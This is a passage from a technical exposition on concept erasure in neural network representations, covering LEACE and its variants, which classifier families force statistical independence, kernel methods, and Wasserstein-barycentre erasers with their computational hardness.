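EleutherAI warns of this effect. In its preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on Oracle LEACE's output often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It therefore recommends ordinary LEACE for training new networks and suspects the oracle version is most useful for a frozen model, which can't adapt to the traces the edit leaves. LEACE and Free Form LEACE can't increase the mutual information with Z because they compute their output from X alone.

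Free Form LEACE allows the eraser to be any function of X and still has a closed-form solution, so the problem is solvable because the constraint is linear, not because the eraser is affine. The Free Form LEACE eraser can be highly nonlinear, but its guarantee covers only affine predictors, so an eraser's complexity is a poor guide to which adversaries it stops.

Other linear constraints work the same way. Gaintseva and colleagues want to swap a concept for its opposite instead of removing it, so they require Cov(X′, Z) = −Cov(X, Z). The best affine edit is LEACE with the subtracted term doubled.

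### When the size of the edit matters

An affine map Px + b achieves linear guardedness exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. This condition leaves most of P undetermined, so LEACE chooses P to keep the edit small.

Older methods often removed much more than necessary. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT's vectors, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection deleted 360, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

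Belrose and colleagues also compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal, an older method that satisfies the same constraint with an orthogonal projection. They removed parts of speech from the input to every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B and measured how well it predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The score was 0.69 both without an edit and after deleting random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal. Since both methods remove the linear information about parts of speech, they attribute the difference to the extra damage that spectral attribute removal does to other information. A researcher who used only that method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

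The difference can disappear if someone retrains the part of the model that reads the edited vectors. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier refitted on either output makes the same predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum and the fit uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). LEACE and spectral attribute removal delete the same directions, so the smaller edit matters mainly when the later layers stay fixed, as they did in LLaMA, or when the refit includes a penalty.

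LEACE can also make some vectors longer, since its projection is usually not orthogonal. In early experiments on whole networks, the vectors at some layers grew until the model's outputs were no longer valid numbers. Belrose and colleagues solved this by using a weighted average of LEACE's matrix and the orthogonal one. If both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero, so does any weighted average of them, so the guarantee still holds.

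### Equal means overall and within a task

Linear guardedness equalises averages over the whole population, but not among people who share a profession or a diagnosis. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for short biographies, with gender as the protected attribute and profession as the task. They measured the gap between genders in how often the classifier recognised members of a profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the edit, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

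He and colleagues prove that a conflict arises here whenever the task and the attribute are associated. In their hospital example, suppose an eraser gives patients with and without chest tubes the same mean vector, both overall and within each diagnosis. The mean then depends only on the diagnosis, so call it m₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for the others. If a share s of the patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, the overall mean for patients with tubes is s m₁ + (1 − s) m₀. The share is different among patients without tubes, so the two overall means can be equal only if m₁ = m₀, and then no affine predictor can detect the collapsed lung either.

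The designer has to give something up. After applying LEACE, He and colleagues could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant equalises the mean representations of patients with and without tubes within each diagnosis, but it leaves any information about tubes that can be inferred from the diagnosis itself. SPLINCE, Holstege and colleagues' 2025 eraser, keeps LEACE's constraint on the protected attribute and also preserves the representation's covariance with the task label.

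### LEACE on the two normals

In the running example, X has mean 0 for both values of Z, so Σ_XZ is zero, and LEACE and the other two erasers return X unchanged. Free Form LEACE's formula includes the posterior but multiplies it by zero here.

The best classifier therefore does as well after the edit as before it. *MANCE* (2026) describes the same problem in practice, where LEACE matches the class means but a nonlinear probe can still recover the concept from differences in the class variances.

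## Which families of classifiers already force independence

Guarding against affine predictors requires equal class means, and guarding against all measurable predictors requires independence. The theorem on linear guardedness also covers many of the families in between. In these families, the adversary may use any affine function b + Aφ(x), where φ(x) is a vector of chosen functions of x, known as *features*. Each predictor is therefore an affine predictor that receives φ(X) instead of X. So if φ(X) has a finite mean, no predictor in the family beats the best constant under any convex loss exactly when φ(X) has the same mean in every class.

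A family of classifiers forces independence when any two distributions that agree on the averages of all its features must be identical. If the features have adjustable parameters, agreeing means that the averages match at every parameter setting.

| Adversary's predictors | What must have the same average in every category | Does this force independence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affine | Each coordinate of x | No |
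| Polynomials of degree N | Each product of up to N coordinates | No, whatever N is |
| Polynomials of every degree | Each product of coordinates | Yes for bounded data, otherwise not always |
| Thresholds on linear scores | Whether w·x exceeds t, for every w and t | Yes |
| Single ReLU units | max(w·x − t, 0), for every w and t | Yes |
| Kernel machines with a characteristic kernel | The similarity k(x, c), for every point c | Yes |

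### Polynomials

A polynomial predictor of degree N scores each category with a polynomial in the coordinates of x, with at most N coordinates multiplied together in any term. The average of such a product, for example E[X₁²X₃], is a *moment*, and its order is the number of factors (three here). Quirke and Belrose extend the theorem on linear guardedness to these predictors. If every category has the same moments up to order N, no polynomial of degree N beats the best constant under any convex loss. If one of these moments differs between categories, a polynomial of degree N can do better under cross-entropy.

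The number of conditions grows quickly with N. For BERT's 768-coordinate vectors, each category has 768 moments to match at degree 1, 296,064 at degree 2 and about 76 million at degree 3.

In the running example of two normals with standard deviations 1 and 2, the best quadratic predictor lowers the squared error from 0.50 to about 0.44, while the best predictor of any kind reaches 0.42. Under cross-entropy, the best quadratic predictor is also the best of any kind, because the log-odds that Z = 1 are the quadratic (3/8)x² − ln 2. A mean and a covariance matrix determine a normal distribution completely, so if the representation is normally distributed within every category, guarding against quadratics already forces independence.

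Without that assumption, no finite degree is enough. Let Z be a fair coin. When Z = 0, X is standard normal. When Z = 1, X is −√3, 0 or √3, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first five moments agree:

| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard normal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Three points | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

No polynomial of degree five or less predicts the category better than a constant here, but checking whether x is one of the three points separates the two categories perfectly, because a normal variable lands on one of them with probability zero. An adversary without exact arithmetic can answer "1" whenever x is within 0.1 of one of the points and be right about 94% of the time.

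The same construction works at any degree, because n suitably chosen points can match the first 2n − 1 moments of the normal distribution. So for every N, there are two distributions that no polynomial of degree N can distinguish but another simple rule separates perfectly.

Low-order moments still matter in practice. Quirke and Belrose cite evidence that neural networks learn to use means and covariances before higher moments. An eraser that equalises means and covariances, such as their QLEACE, therefore removes what a network would usually learn first, but a network that trains for longer can use the higher moments.

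### Matching every moment

Matching moments of every order is enough to force independence if the data is bounded, as it is for an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 255. On a closed, bounded region, polynomials can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. Equal moments therefore give equal averages for all continuous functions, and those averages determine the distribution. Matching every moment is also enough if the probability of large values falls at least exponentially, as it does for a normal distribution.

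It isn't enough for the lognormal distribution. When Z = 0, let ln X be standard normal. When Z = 1, multiply the density of X by 1 + sin(2π ln x). Writing u for ln x and g for the standard normal density, the difference between the two nth moments is

∫ eⁿᵘ sin(2πu) g(u) du.

Since eⁿᵘ g(u) equals e^{n²/2} g(u − n), this is e^{n²/2} times the average of sin(2πu) when u is normal with mean n. The sine has period 1, so changing the mean from n to 0 doesn't change the average, which is 0 by symmetry. Every moment is therefore the same in both categories, and no polynomial beats a constant. But if Z is a fair coin, the rule "answer 1 if the fractional part of ln x is below one half" is right about 66% of the time.

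Numbers stored in a computer are always bounded, so the lognormal example can't occur exactly in stored data. This doesn't help the designer much, because the polynomials required may have a very high degree. If X takes m distinct values along a single coordinate, polynomials of degree m − 1 can express every function of X, but m may be in the billions.

### Thresholds on a linear score

Suppose the adversary answers "yes" when a linear score w·x exceeds a threshold t, and only this decision counts, not the size of the score. If "yes" is equally frequent in every category for every w and t, then P(w·X > t | Z = z) is the same for every z. Each one-dimensional projection w·X therefore has the same distribution in every category. By the Cramér-Wold theorem of 1936, the distributions of these projections determine the distribution of X, so X is independent of Z.

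*DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) gives an argument of this kind for threshold functions of w·x. The difference of two threshold functions is 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere. Weighted sums of these differences give step functions, and limits of step functions give every bounded measurable function of w·x, including sin(w·x) and cos(w·x). So if every threshold function has the same average in two categories, every such sine and cosine does too. The averages for all w form the Fourier transform of a category's distribution, which determines that distribution, so the two categories have the same distribution.

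In the running example, X is linearly guarded, but the best threshold rule still predicts Z correctly about 58% of the time. The rule outputs 1 if x is above 1.36, which is true of 25% of the points with Z = 1 and 9% of those with Z = 0.

The two facts are compatible because linear guardedness covers only convex losses on the score, and the error count is not convex. A logistic regression trained on the running example would give x a weight of zero, so it would not produce the cut-off at 1.36. An adversary who searches for the cut-off directly can find it, and can then assign Z = 1 a probability of 74% above the cut-off and 45% below it. This lowers the cross-entropy from 1 bit to about 0.965.

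Ravfogel and colleagues also define guardedness in terms of accuracy because, they note, a classifier can be right every time and still have a cross-entropy close to that of a coin toss. For example, if it always gives the correct label a probability of 51%, its cross-entropy is 0.97 bits. A single classifier's loss can therefore understate how well it predicts the label. This is less of a problem for the V-information of the whole log-linear family (linear scores followed by a softmax), because the adversary can multiply all the weights by a large number, which turns the 51% into near certainty.

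Under the accuracy-based definition, a representation is ε-guarded if no linear classifier beats the best constant's accuracy by ε or more. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, when the two categories are equally common, any binary linear classifier then gives each answer at nearly the same rate in both categories, with the differences for the two answers adding up to at most 4ε. If no linear classifier beats the best constant at all, these differences are zero for every linear classifier at every threshold, and by the Cramér-Wold theorem the representation X is independent of the category Z. Guarding against linear classifiers alone therefore requires full independence when it is measured by accuracy with no tolerance.

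### Predictions that reveal the attribute

Ravfogel and colleagues also examine whether a classifier trained on guarded vectors for another task can reveal the protected attribute through its predictions. Several earlier papers had assumed it can't.

The positive result is for binary predictions. It assumes that the vectors are ε-guarded against classifiers that compare a linear score with a threshold and report one of two fixed probabilities, δ or 1 − δ. Feeding the decision of one such classifier into another gives a third classifier of the same kind. The vectors are already ε-guarded against this third classifier, so the predictions carry at most ε of V-information about Z.

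This assumption is strong because it concerns thresholds. If the attribute is balanced and δ is anything other than one half, V-information of exactly zero already implies independence. The theorem doesn't cover vectors that are guarded only against ordinary log-linear classifiers. In the running example, X is guarded against those classifiers, but the binary prediction "above 1.36" is nearly three times as common when Z = 1.

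With more than two output classes, the predictions can reveal Z completely. In the earlier example of the four points (±1, ±1), Z records whether the signs match. A single threshold, x₁ + x₂ > 1, isolates one point and predicts Z with 75% accuracy. A classifier with four outputs can instead use the weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), one for each quadrant. At the point (1, 1), the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the softmax gives the correct quadrant a probability of 78% when α = 1 and 99.5% when α = 3. A second linear classifier, given only the predicted quadrant, can then identify Z without error.

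Each of the four scores averages zero for both values of Z, so only the nonlinear last step makes the predictions informative. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the example to any number of regions with straight boundaries, provided all the points in a region share the same Z. *LEACE* acknowledges this leak in a footnote and points out that a classifier stacked on top of a softmax isn't a linear predictor. But a language model also ends in a softmax over its vocabulary, so the words it predicts may still reveal an attribute that was linearly erased from its last layer.

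Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's vectors for short biographies. They removed gender with RLACE, which trains a projection against a log-linear adversary. They then trained two log-linear classifiers together so that the first passed as much information about gender as possible to the second. When the first classifier had four to eight outputs, the second recovered gender perfectly.

This shows that such a classifier exists, but not that people would train one by accident. In a separate test with 15 pairs of professions, binary classifiers trained to predict the profession revealed much less about gender than those trained to reveal gender. The classifiers trained to reveal gender did recover some information about it on held-out data, which Ravfogel and colleagues attribute to RLACE not generalising perfectly. Thresholds may be another cause, since RLACE guards only against ordinary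 log-linear classifiers, and applying a threshold can reveal information that those classifiers can't use.

### A single neuron

A *ReLU unit*, a standard component of neural networks, computes max(w·x − t, 0). In the running example, the unit max(x, 0) averages 0.40 when Z = 0 and 0.80 when Z = 1, so even an adversary limited to one such unit followed by an affine function can use X to lower its cross-entropy in predicting Z.

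Guarding against all networks of this size forces independence. The average of max(w·X − t, 0) is the area under the curve P(w·X > s) from s = t upwards. If two categories have the same area for every t, they must have the same curve, so w·X has the same distribution in both. Since this holds for every w, the Cramér-Wold theorem implies that X also has the same distribution in both categories.

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) proves a more general result about how rich the discriminator in a generative adversarial network must be to tell any two distributions apart. The discriminator is a network that tries to distinguish real data from the realistic data another network learns to produce. Sums of single neurons can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region exactly when the activation function (the function a neuron applies to its linear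 score) is continuous and not a polynomial. For ReLU units, weights of limited size are enough, because scaling the weights only scales the output.

The exception for polynomials shows that the number of neurons matters less than their activation function. If every hidden neuron squares its linear score, a network with a single hidden layer computes only quadratic functions, however many neurons it has. Guarding against all such networks requires only equal means and second moments. The three-point distribution matches the normal in both, but a ReLU network with a single hidden neuron can distinguish the two distributions.

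*DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* covers activation functions that rise from 0 to 1 in an S shape, such as the logistic function. If every neuron of this type has the same average output under two distributions, the distributions are the same. With large enough weights, such a neuron is almost a hard threshold.

Guarding against a network with a single hidden ReLU unit and adjustable weights requires full independence, just as guarding against all measurable predictors does. Restricting the adversary to small neural networks therefore doesn't make the condition easier to satisfy exactly.

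### Characteristic kernels

A kernel is a similarity function. A common one is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, c) = exp(−|x − c|²/2), which is 1 when x = c and falls towards 0 as the vectors move apart. A kernel machine scores x by a weighted sum of its similarities to chosen points. Guarding against these scores requires the average similarity E[k(X, c) | Z = z] to be the same in every category, for every point c.

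Equal averages force independence if the kernel is characteristic, as the Gaussian kernel is. In the running example, the average Gaussian similarity to the point 0 is 0.71 when Z = 0 and 0.45 when Z = 1. The polynomial kernel (1 + x·c)^N isn't characteristic, because its averages depend only on the moments up to order N. With N = 5, its averages are the same for the normal and the three-point distribution.

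HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, turns this into a single number. A kernel k gives every vector x a list of features φ(x), usually infinitely long, such that φ(x)·φ(c) = k(x, c). HSIC is the sum of the squared singular values of the cross-covariance between the features of X and the features of Z. If both kernels are ordinary inner products, the features are the coordinates and, as Akbari and colleagues explain, HSIC is the sum of the squared entries of Σ_XZ.

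For a categorical Z, a natural kernel is 1 when two labels match and 0 when they differ. Then

HSIC = Σ_j P(Z = j)² ‖μ_j − μ‖²,

where μ_j is the average of φ(X) in category j and μ is the overall average. In the running example, HSIC is 0 if the kernel on X is the ordinary product and about 0.012 if it is Gaussian. The second number looks small, although the best classifier has an accuracy of 66%. HSIC's size depends on the kernel, so only its zero has a direct meaning for an adversary.

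Akbari and colleagues estimate HSIC from n samples with

(1/n²) trace(KHLH).

K holds the kernel's value for every pair of vectors, and L does the same for every pair of labels. H subtracts averages. Because the formula is explicit and smooth, a designer can train an eraser to make its value small.

### Projecting in kernel feature space

One shortcut is to map each vector x to its kernel features φ(x), apply a linear eraser there so that every category has the same average features, and rely on the kernel being characteristic. Akbari and colleagues place kSAL and KCE, two earlier kernel versions of linear erasers, in this group.

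The shortcut fails even if the averages match perfectly. The characteristic property guarantees that if a random vector X′ has the same average features in every category, then X′ is independent of Z. But the projection edits the feature lists, and an edited list usually isn't φ(x′) for any vector x′, so the property doesn't apply. Equal averages guarantee only that affine predictors gain nothing from the edited lists.

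The running example shows the problem with two features, φ(x) = (x, x²). The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, 4), so a linear eraser removes the second direction and replaces each pair with (x, 2.5). Both averages are now (0, 2.5), but each pair still contains x, so an adversary can square x and do exactly as well as before. The original pairs all lie on a parabola, but almost none of the edited pairs do, since that would require x² = 2.5.

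A characteristic kernel doesn't help, even though its feature list is infinitely long. With two categories, the eraser deletes a single direction, the difference between the class averages. Two vectors x and y would become indistinguishable only if φ(x) − φ(y) were a multiple of that difference. For a characteristic kernel, this would mean that the two class distributions differ only at x and y, which is impossible if both have densities. Different vectors therefore still have different features after the edit, and the projection removes none of the mutual information.

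A designer who needs an ordinary vector as output must choose some x′ whose features φ(x′) are close to the edited ones. The averages of φ(x′) may then differ between categories again, so even the guarantee against predictors linear in the features is lost.

Akbari and colleagues argue that linear erasure in feature space gives independence only if the features are approximately normal. For a categorical attribute, even normal features aren't enough. For example, if X is standard normal and Z records whether |X| exceeds 1, their covariance is zero, but X determines Z. Zero covariance implies independence when X and Z are *jointly* normal, which a categorical Z can't be.

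Akbari and colleagues instead edit the vector itself and require the features of the edited vector to have equal averages. This condition is correct, but it puts the eraser inside the kernel, and the problem has no closed-form solution.

### Small gains and efficient classifiers

Thresholds, ReLU units and characteristic kernels force independence only if an adversary using them gains exactly nothing. If the adversary gains even a little, one using another family may gain a lot. For example, let X be a whole number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely, and let Z record whether X is odd. No threshold on X predicts Z correctly more than 50.1% of the time, but checking whether X is odd predicts it every time.

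*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* proves that if the family is rich enough and the largest gap over its members tends to zero, the two distributions converge *weakly*, which means that the averages of any fixed bounded continuous function under the two distributions converge. But the total variation distance may not shrink at all. If we divide X by 1,000 and repeat the example with finer and finer grids, the odd and even points both approach the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, but they never overlap, so the total variation distance stays at 1.

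Encryption is an extreme case. Suppose each item's vector consists of a public key made freshly for that item and Z encrypted with that key, and the designer destroys the matching secret key. The vector determines Z, because an encrypted message has only one decryption. An adversary with unlimited time could find Z by trying every possible secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, any *efficient* algorithm beats guessing by at most a *negligible* amount. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the key's length, and an amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than any inverse power of that length.

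Efficient classifiers include every threshold on a linear score, so if their gain were exactly zero, the vector would have to be independent of Z. With the cipher, the vector can still depend on Z because some efficient classifiers do gain something, but far too little to be useful.

The scheme needs a fresh key for each item. If the designer encrypted every item with the same key, a short program containing that key could decrypt all the vectors. The definition of guardedness compares the best predictor in the family with the best constant, whether or not an adversary could find that predictor. The vectors would therefore not be guarded against efficient classifiers, although someone without the key still couldn't read them.

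In 1949 Claude Shannon defined *perfect secrecy* as independence between the encrypted message and the original. One way to achieve it is to toss a fair coin for each item and reverse Z if the coin lands heads. The result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Z was, so no classifier can learn anything about Z from it without knowing how the coin landed. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a key with at least as much uncertainty as the message. Everyday encryption uses short keys for long messages, so it lacks independence and relies on the limits of computation. Independence is therefore necessary to guard against all classifiers, but not to guard against only the efficient ones if the designer accepts that they may make a negligible gain.

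This weaker goal is hard to apply to erasure. Belrose and colleagues suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. They conjecture that protecting X from general nonlinear adversaries without destroying other information is feasible only for someone who knows in detail how the data arose. Cryptographers also design ciphers to be hard to read and spend years trying to break them, but nobody designs a neural network's representations that way. If an attribute survives in a form that current probes miss, we have no comparable reason to expect better probes to miss it too.

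## Why independence has no general least-squares formula

LEACE finds the smallest edit that leaves no covariance with Z. To stop every classifier, the designer has to solve a harder problem:

minimise E‖X′ − X‖² subject to X′ being independent of Z.

Here the eraser is an oracle eraser that may add random noise. A solution exists whenever X has finite variance, but no general formula like LEACE's gives it. Orthogonal projection no longer applies, and no finite list of averages, such as means and covariances, is enough to determine the best edit.

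### Where projection fails

Projection works for LEACE because the sum of two variables that are uncorrelated with Z is also uncorrelated with Z. But two variables can each be independent of Z while their sum is not. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be two fair coin tosses, each recorded as 1 or −1, with Z as their product. An adversary who sees only one toss learns nothing about Z, because the other toss is equally likely to match it or not. But X₁ + X₂ is 2 or −2 when Z = 1 and 0 when Z = −1, so the sum determines Z.

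The variables independent of Z therefore don't form a subspace. They don't even form a convex set, because a convex set contains the midpoint of any two of its members. The midpoint of X₁ and X₂ is half their sum, so it also determines Z.

Without convexity, there can be more than one nearest point. Suppose the representation is the pair X = (X₁, X₂). The edits (X₁, 0) and (0, X₂) are each independent of Z. Each has a mean squared distance of 1 from X, and a calculation below shows that no permitted edit is closer. Orthogonal projection gives only one nearest point, so it can't solve this problem. The average of the two edits is X/2, which determines Z completely. Averaging two linearly guarded edits does preserve linear guardedness, which is why Belrose and colleagues could average LEACE's matrix with an orthogonal one and keep the guarantee.

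### Why no finite list of moments is enough

LEACE needs only means and covariances. Adding third or fourth moments would not give a formula for independence, and neither would adding any number of higher moments.

Suppose a rule takes the proportion of each category and all the moments of X within each category up to order N, and returns an eraser. Suppose also that this eraser is always the best one. Let Z be a fair coin, and consider two cases:

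- X is standard normal for both values of Z. It is already independent of Z, so the best edit is to change nothing, and the rule must return X′ = X.
- X is standard normal when Z = 0, and when Z = 1 it has a different distribution with the same first N moments. The rule receives exactly the same numbers as in the first case, so it returns X′ = X again. But here X depends on Z, and the rule has left it unprotected.

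It remains to find a suitable distribution for Z = 1. For N = 5, start with the three-point variable Y from the previous section, which is −√3, 0 or √3 and has the same first five moments as a standard normal. Let G be a standard normal variable independent of Y, and set

X = √0.99 · Y + 0.1 · G.

If Y were normal, X would be standard normal. The first five moments of X depend only on the first five moments of Y and G, so they equal those of a standard normal even though Y has only three values. The density of X has three narrow peaks, at about −1.72, 0 and 1.72. A classifier that predicts "1" when X is within 0.2 of a peak is right about 86% of the time. The same construction works for larger N if Y has more values.

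Without the noise G, X could take only three values in the second case, and the rule might return an eraser that changes only those values. In the first case, this eraser would change X with probability zero, because a normal variable has probability zero of landing on them. With the noise added, both distributions have a positive density everywhere, so an eraser that changes X with probability zero in the first case also does so in the second.

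A rule can always achieve independence by sending every vector to the same point, but in the first case that is far from the smallest edit. Using infinitely many moments doesn't help in general either, since the two categories in the previous section's lognormal example agree on every moment. Any general solution therefore has to use more of the distribution than its moments, which is easy for a single number.

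### Moving every category to one target

X′ is independent of Z exactly when it has the same distribution in every category. We call this common distribution the target, ν, and write μ_z for the distribution of X within category z. The designer chooses the target and how to move each μ_z onto it.

Take the target as given. Within category z, the eraser pairs each original vector with an edited one, and the originals follow μ_z while the edited vectors follow ν. Among all such pairings, the lowest possible mean squared distance is W²(μ_z, ν), the squared *Wasserstein distance* between the two distributions. So every eraser with target ν satisfies

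E‖X′ − X‖² ≥ Σ_z P(Z = z) W²(μ_z, ν),

and an eraser that uses the cheapest pairing in every category attains equality. Only the choice of ν is left, and the best ν is the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. This distribution is the *Wasserstein barycentre* of the categories. The name comes from an analogy with points, whose weighted mean minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to them.

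Agueh and Carlier (2010), in *Barycenters in the Wasserstein space*, introduced this barycentre for any number of distributions and proved that it exists whenever they all have finite second moments. It is unique if at least one of the distributions *vanishes on small sets*, meaning it gives probability zero to every set of lower dimension than the space, such as a curve in the plane. Any distribution with a density has this property. In the two-coin example, both categories consist of isolated points, so neither meets this condition, and there are two equally good targets.

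With two categories, the barycentre follows from the cheapest pairing of one category with the other. If x₀ and x₁ are a pair, the eraser sends both to the weighted average P(Z = 0)x₀ + P(Z = 1)x₁. The minimum mean squared edit is then

P(Z = 0) P(Z = 1) W²(μ₀, μ₁).

For the two coins, each point of one category is at a squared distance of 4 from both points of the other. W² is therefore 4 no matter how the points are paired, and the minimum is ¼ × 4 = 1, as claimed above.

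With more than two categories, pairs become groups of one vector from each category, and the eraser sends every member of a group to the group's weighted average. The best grouping keeps the members of each group as close together as possible. Agueh and Carlier prove that finding this grouping is equivalent to finding the barycentre when every category's distribution assigns zero probability to small sets.

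The mean of the barycentre is the overall mean of X. The minimum squared change is therefore the sum of the change needed to move each category's mean to the overall mean and the change needed to solve the same problem once all the means agree. Oracle LEACE makes only the first change, so the second is the additional change that independence requires.

### When an eraser has to toss coins

If a category's distribution assigns zero probability to small sets, the way to move it that minimizes mean squared distance is a deterministic map. Agueh and Carlier take this result from Brenier and McCann, who showed that the map is always the gradient of a convex function.

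Randomness may be necessary if the data has *atoms*, single values with positive probability. Suppose the two categories are equally common, X is always 0 in one, and X is −1 or 1 with equal probability in the other. The target is then −½ or ½ with equal probability, so the eraser has to map each 0 to one of these values at random. Quirke and Belrose point out that no deterministic map can turn a single point into a normal distribution. They assume that deterministic maps suffice for real-world datasets.

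A finite dataset, taken literally, consists entirely of atoms. If one category has three examples and the other has two, each example carries a third of the probability in the first category and half in the second. The examples can't be paired one to one, so the optimal transport plan has to split some of them between several destinations.

### Cases with an explicit solution

If the categories differ only by a shift, their distributions are identical once their means are equal, so the second part of the cost is zero. Oracle LEACE then gives full independence with the smallest possible edit.

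When X is a single number, the cheapest pairing preserves order, so the lowest values go with the lowest and the highest with the highest. The barycentre then has an explicit formula in terms of *quantile functions*. The quantile function F⁻¹(t) gives the value below which a share t of the distribution lies, so F⁻¹(0.5) is the median. The quantile function of the target is the weighted average of the categories' quantile functions:

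F⁻¹(t) = Σ_z P(Z = z) F_z⁻¹(t).

The eraser finds each value's rank within its category and replaces the value with the target's value at that rank. For example, it replaces every category's median with the weighted average of the medians.

In the running example, the quantile functions of the two categories are 1 and 2 times the standard normal one, so the target is normal with a standard deviation of 1.5. The eraser multiplies X by 1.5 when Z = 0 and by 0.75 when Z = 1. The mean squared edit is

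½ × (0.5)² × 1 + ½ × (0.25)² × 4 = 0.25,

which is a tenth of the variance of X. The edit lowers the best classifier's accuracy from 66% to 50%.

The earlier comparison of LEACE's variants used an X equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, with Z = 1 in 80% of the odd cases and 20% of the even ones. Here the barycentre eraser needs coin tosses:

| X | Edited value if Z = 0 | Edited value if Z = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
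| 0 | 0.5 with probability ¾, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 with probability ¾, otherwise 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 with probability ¾, otherwise 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 with probability ¾, otherwise 3 |

The values 0.5 and 2.5 then each have probability 30% in both categories, and 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have 10%. The mean squared edit is 0.15, compared with 0.09 for Oracle LEACE, which left Z fully recoverable, and 0.25 for Free Form LEACE.

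Fair prediction uses the same formula, with X as a predicted number such as a salary. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) consider a predictor that can use a sensitive attribute. They show that the most accurate prediction independent of that attribute is distributed as the barycentre of the ordinary regression function's distributions in the different groups. A company can therefore train its model as usual and correct the predictions afterwards. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) restates a related result, that the risk of the best fair predictor equals the unfairness of the best unconstrained one. Unfairness here is the smallest mean squared distance that the groups' predictions must move to reach a common distribution.

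That paper also uses a partial correction, which moves each group a fraction 1 − √α of the way to the barycentre, leaving a fraction √α of the distance and α of the squared distance. In the running example, setting α to ¼ moves both categories halfway, to standard deviations of 1.25 and 1.75. The mean squared edit is then 0.0625, a quarter of the full amount, and the best classifier's accuracy falls from 66% to 58%. This is about half the reduction in accuracy that the full correction achieves, and X′ still depends on Z.

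For normal categories in any number of dimensions, the barycentre is also normal. Its mean is the weighted average of the categories' means. If category i has weight p_i and an invertible covariance matrix Σ_i, the covariance matrix S of the barycentre solves

S = Σ_i p_i (S^{1/2} Σ_i S^{1/2})^{1/2},

where the first Σ on the right is a sum over the categories. Knott and Smith proposed this equation in 1994, and Agueh and Carlier prove that it has exactly one positive definite solution. The map for each category is affine, so it shifts and linearly transforms the vectors.

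S appears on both sides of the equation, so programs normally find it by repeated approximation. If all the covariance matrices have the same principal axes, there is an explicit solution in which S^{1/2} is the weighted average of the Σ_i^{1/2}. This is why the running example averages the standard deviations, not the variances.

There is also an explicit solution for any two normal categories. Let

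T = Σ₀^{−1/2} (Σ₀^{1/2} Σ₁ Σ₀^{1/2})^{1/2} Σ₀^{−1/2}

be the matrix that moves category 0 onto category 1 at the lowest cost, once both have mean zero. The eraser multiplies centred vectors by p₀I + p₁T in category 0 and by p₁I + p₀T⁻¹ in category 1, where I is the identity matrix, and then adds the overall mean. In the running example, T is 2 and the two multipliers are 1.5 and 0.75, as before.

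### How hard the barycentre is to compute

Most representations have hundreds of coordinates and no simple distribution, so a designer would have to compute the barycentre from data. Suppose there are k categories with n vectors each. The barycentre can have a point at the average of any group with one vector from each category, and there are nᵏ such groups. For 18 parts of speech and 1,000 vectors of each, that is 10⁵⁴ groups.

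Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2020) note in *Wasserstein barycenters can be computed in polynomial time in fixed dimension* that some barycentre of the data uses very few of these candidates, at most nk − k + 1, or 17,983 in this example. Finding the right ones is difficult. Many earlier methods guessed a grid of possible points, which limits their accuracy. The 2020 algorithm avoids the grid and finds an exact barycentre in time proportional to (nk)ᵈ times a polynomial in the input size. The running time is polynomial if d is fixed at 2 or 3, but for BERT's 768 coordinates, (nk)ᵈ has more than 3,000 digits.

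Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2021), in *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute*, show that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general, unless P = NP. If P ≠ NP, even the cost of the barycentre can't be computed in time polynomial in n, k, d and the number of digits in the input. This holds even when all the categories have equal weight and every coordinate is 0 or 1.

Their proof uses the *clique* problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k points that are all directly linked to one another. They turn each point into a vector, use k copies of this set of vectors as the k categories, and arrange the vectors so that linked points are close together. Finding the group of vectors that are closest together, with one from each category, then shows whether the network has a clique of size k. Because the clique problem is NP-hard, computing the barycentre is NP-hard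 too.

A formula that a computer could evaluate quickly would be a fast algorithm, so this result also rules out any such formula for the general problem. Its scope is narrower than it may seem, however:

- Both the dimension and the number of categories have to grow. For a fixed number of categories, a standard linear program finds the barycentre in a time polynomial in n and d. With two categories it has about n² variables, so a binary attribute such as the presence of a chest tube escapes the hardness result.
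- The result covers arbitrary sets of points. Normal categories remain tractable in high dimensions because they have so much structure.
- The hard part is finding the smallest edit. If the designer allows only targets made up of vectors already in the data, a linear program finds the best one in polynomial time, and its cost is at most twice the minimum. The edited data is still exactly independent of the category.

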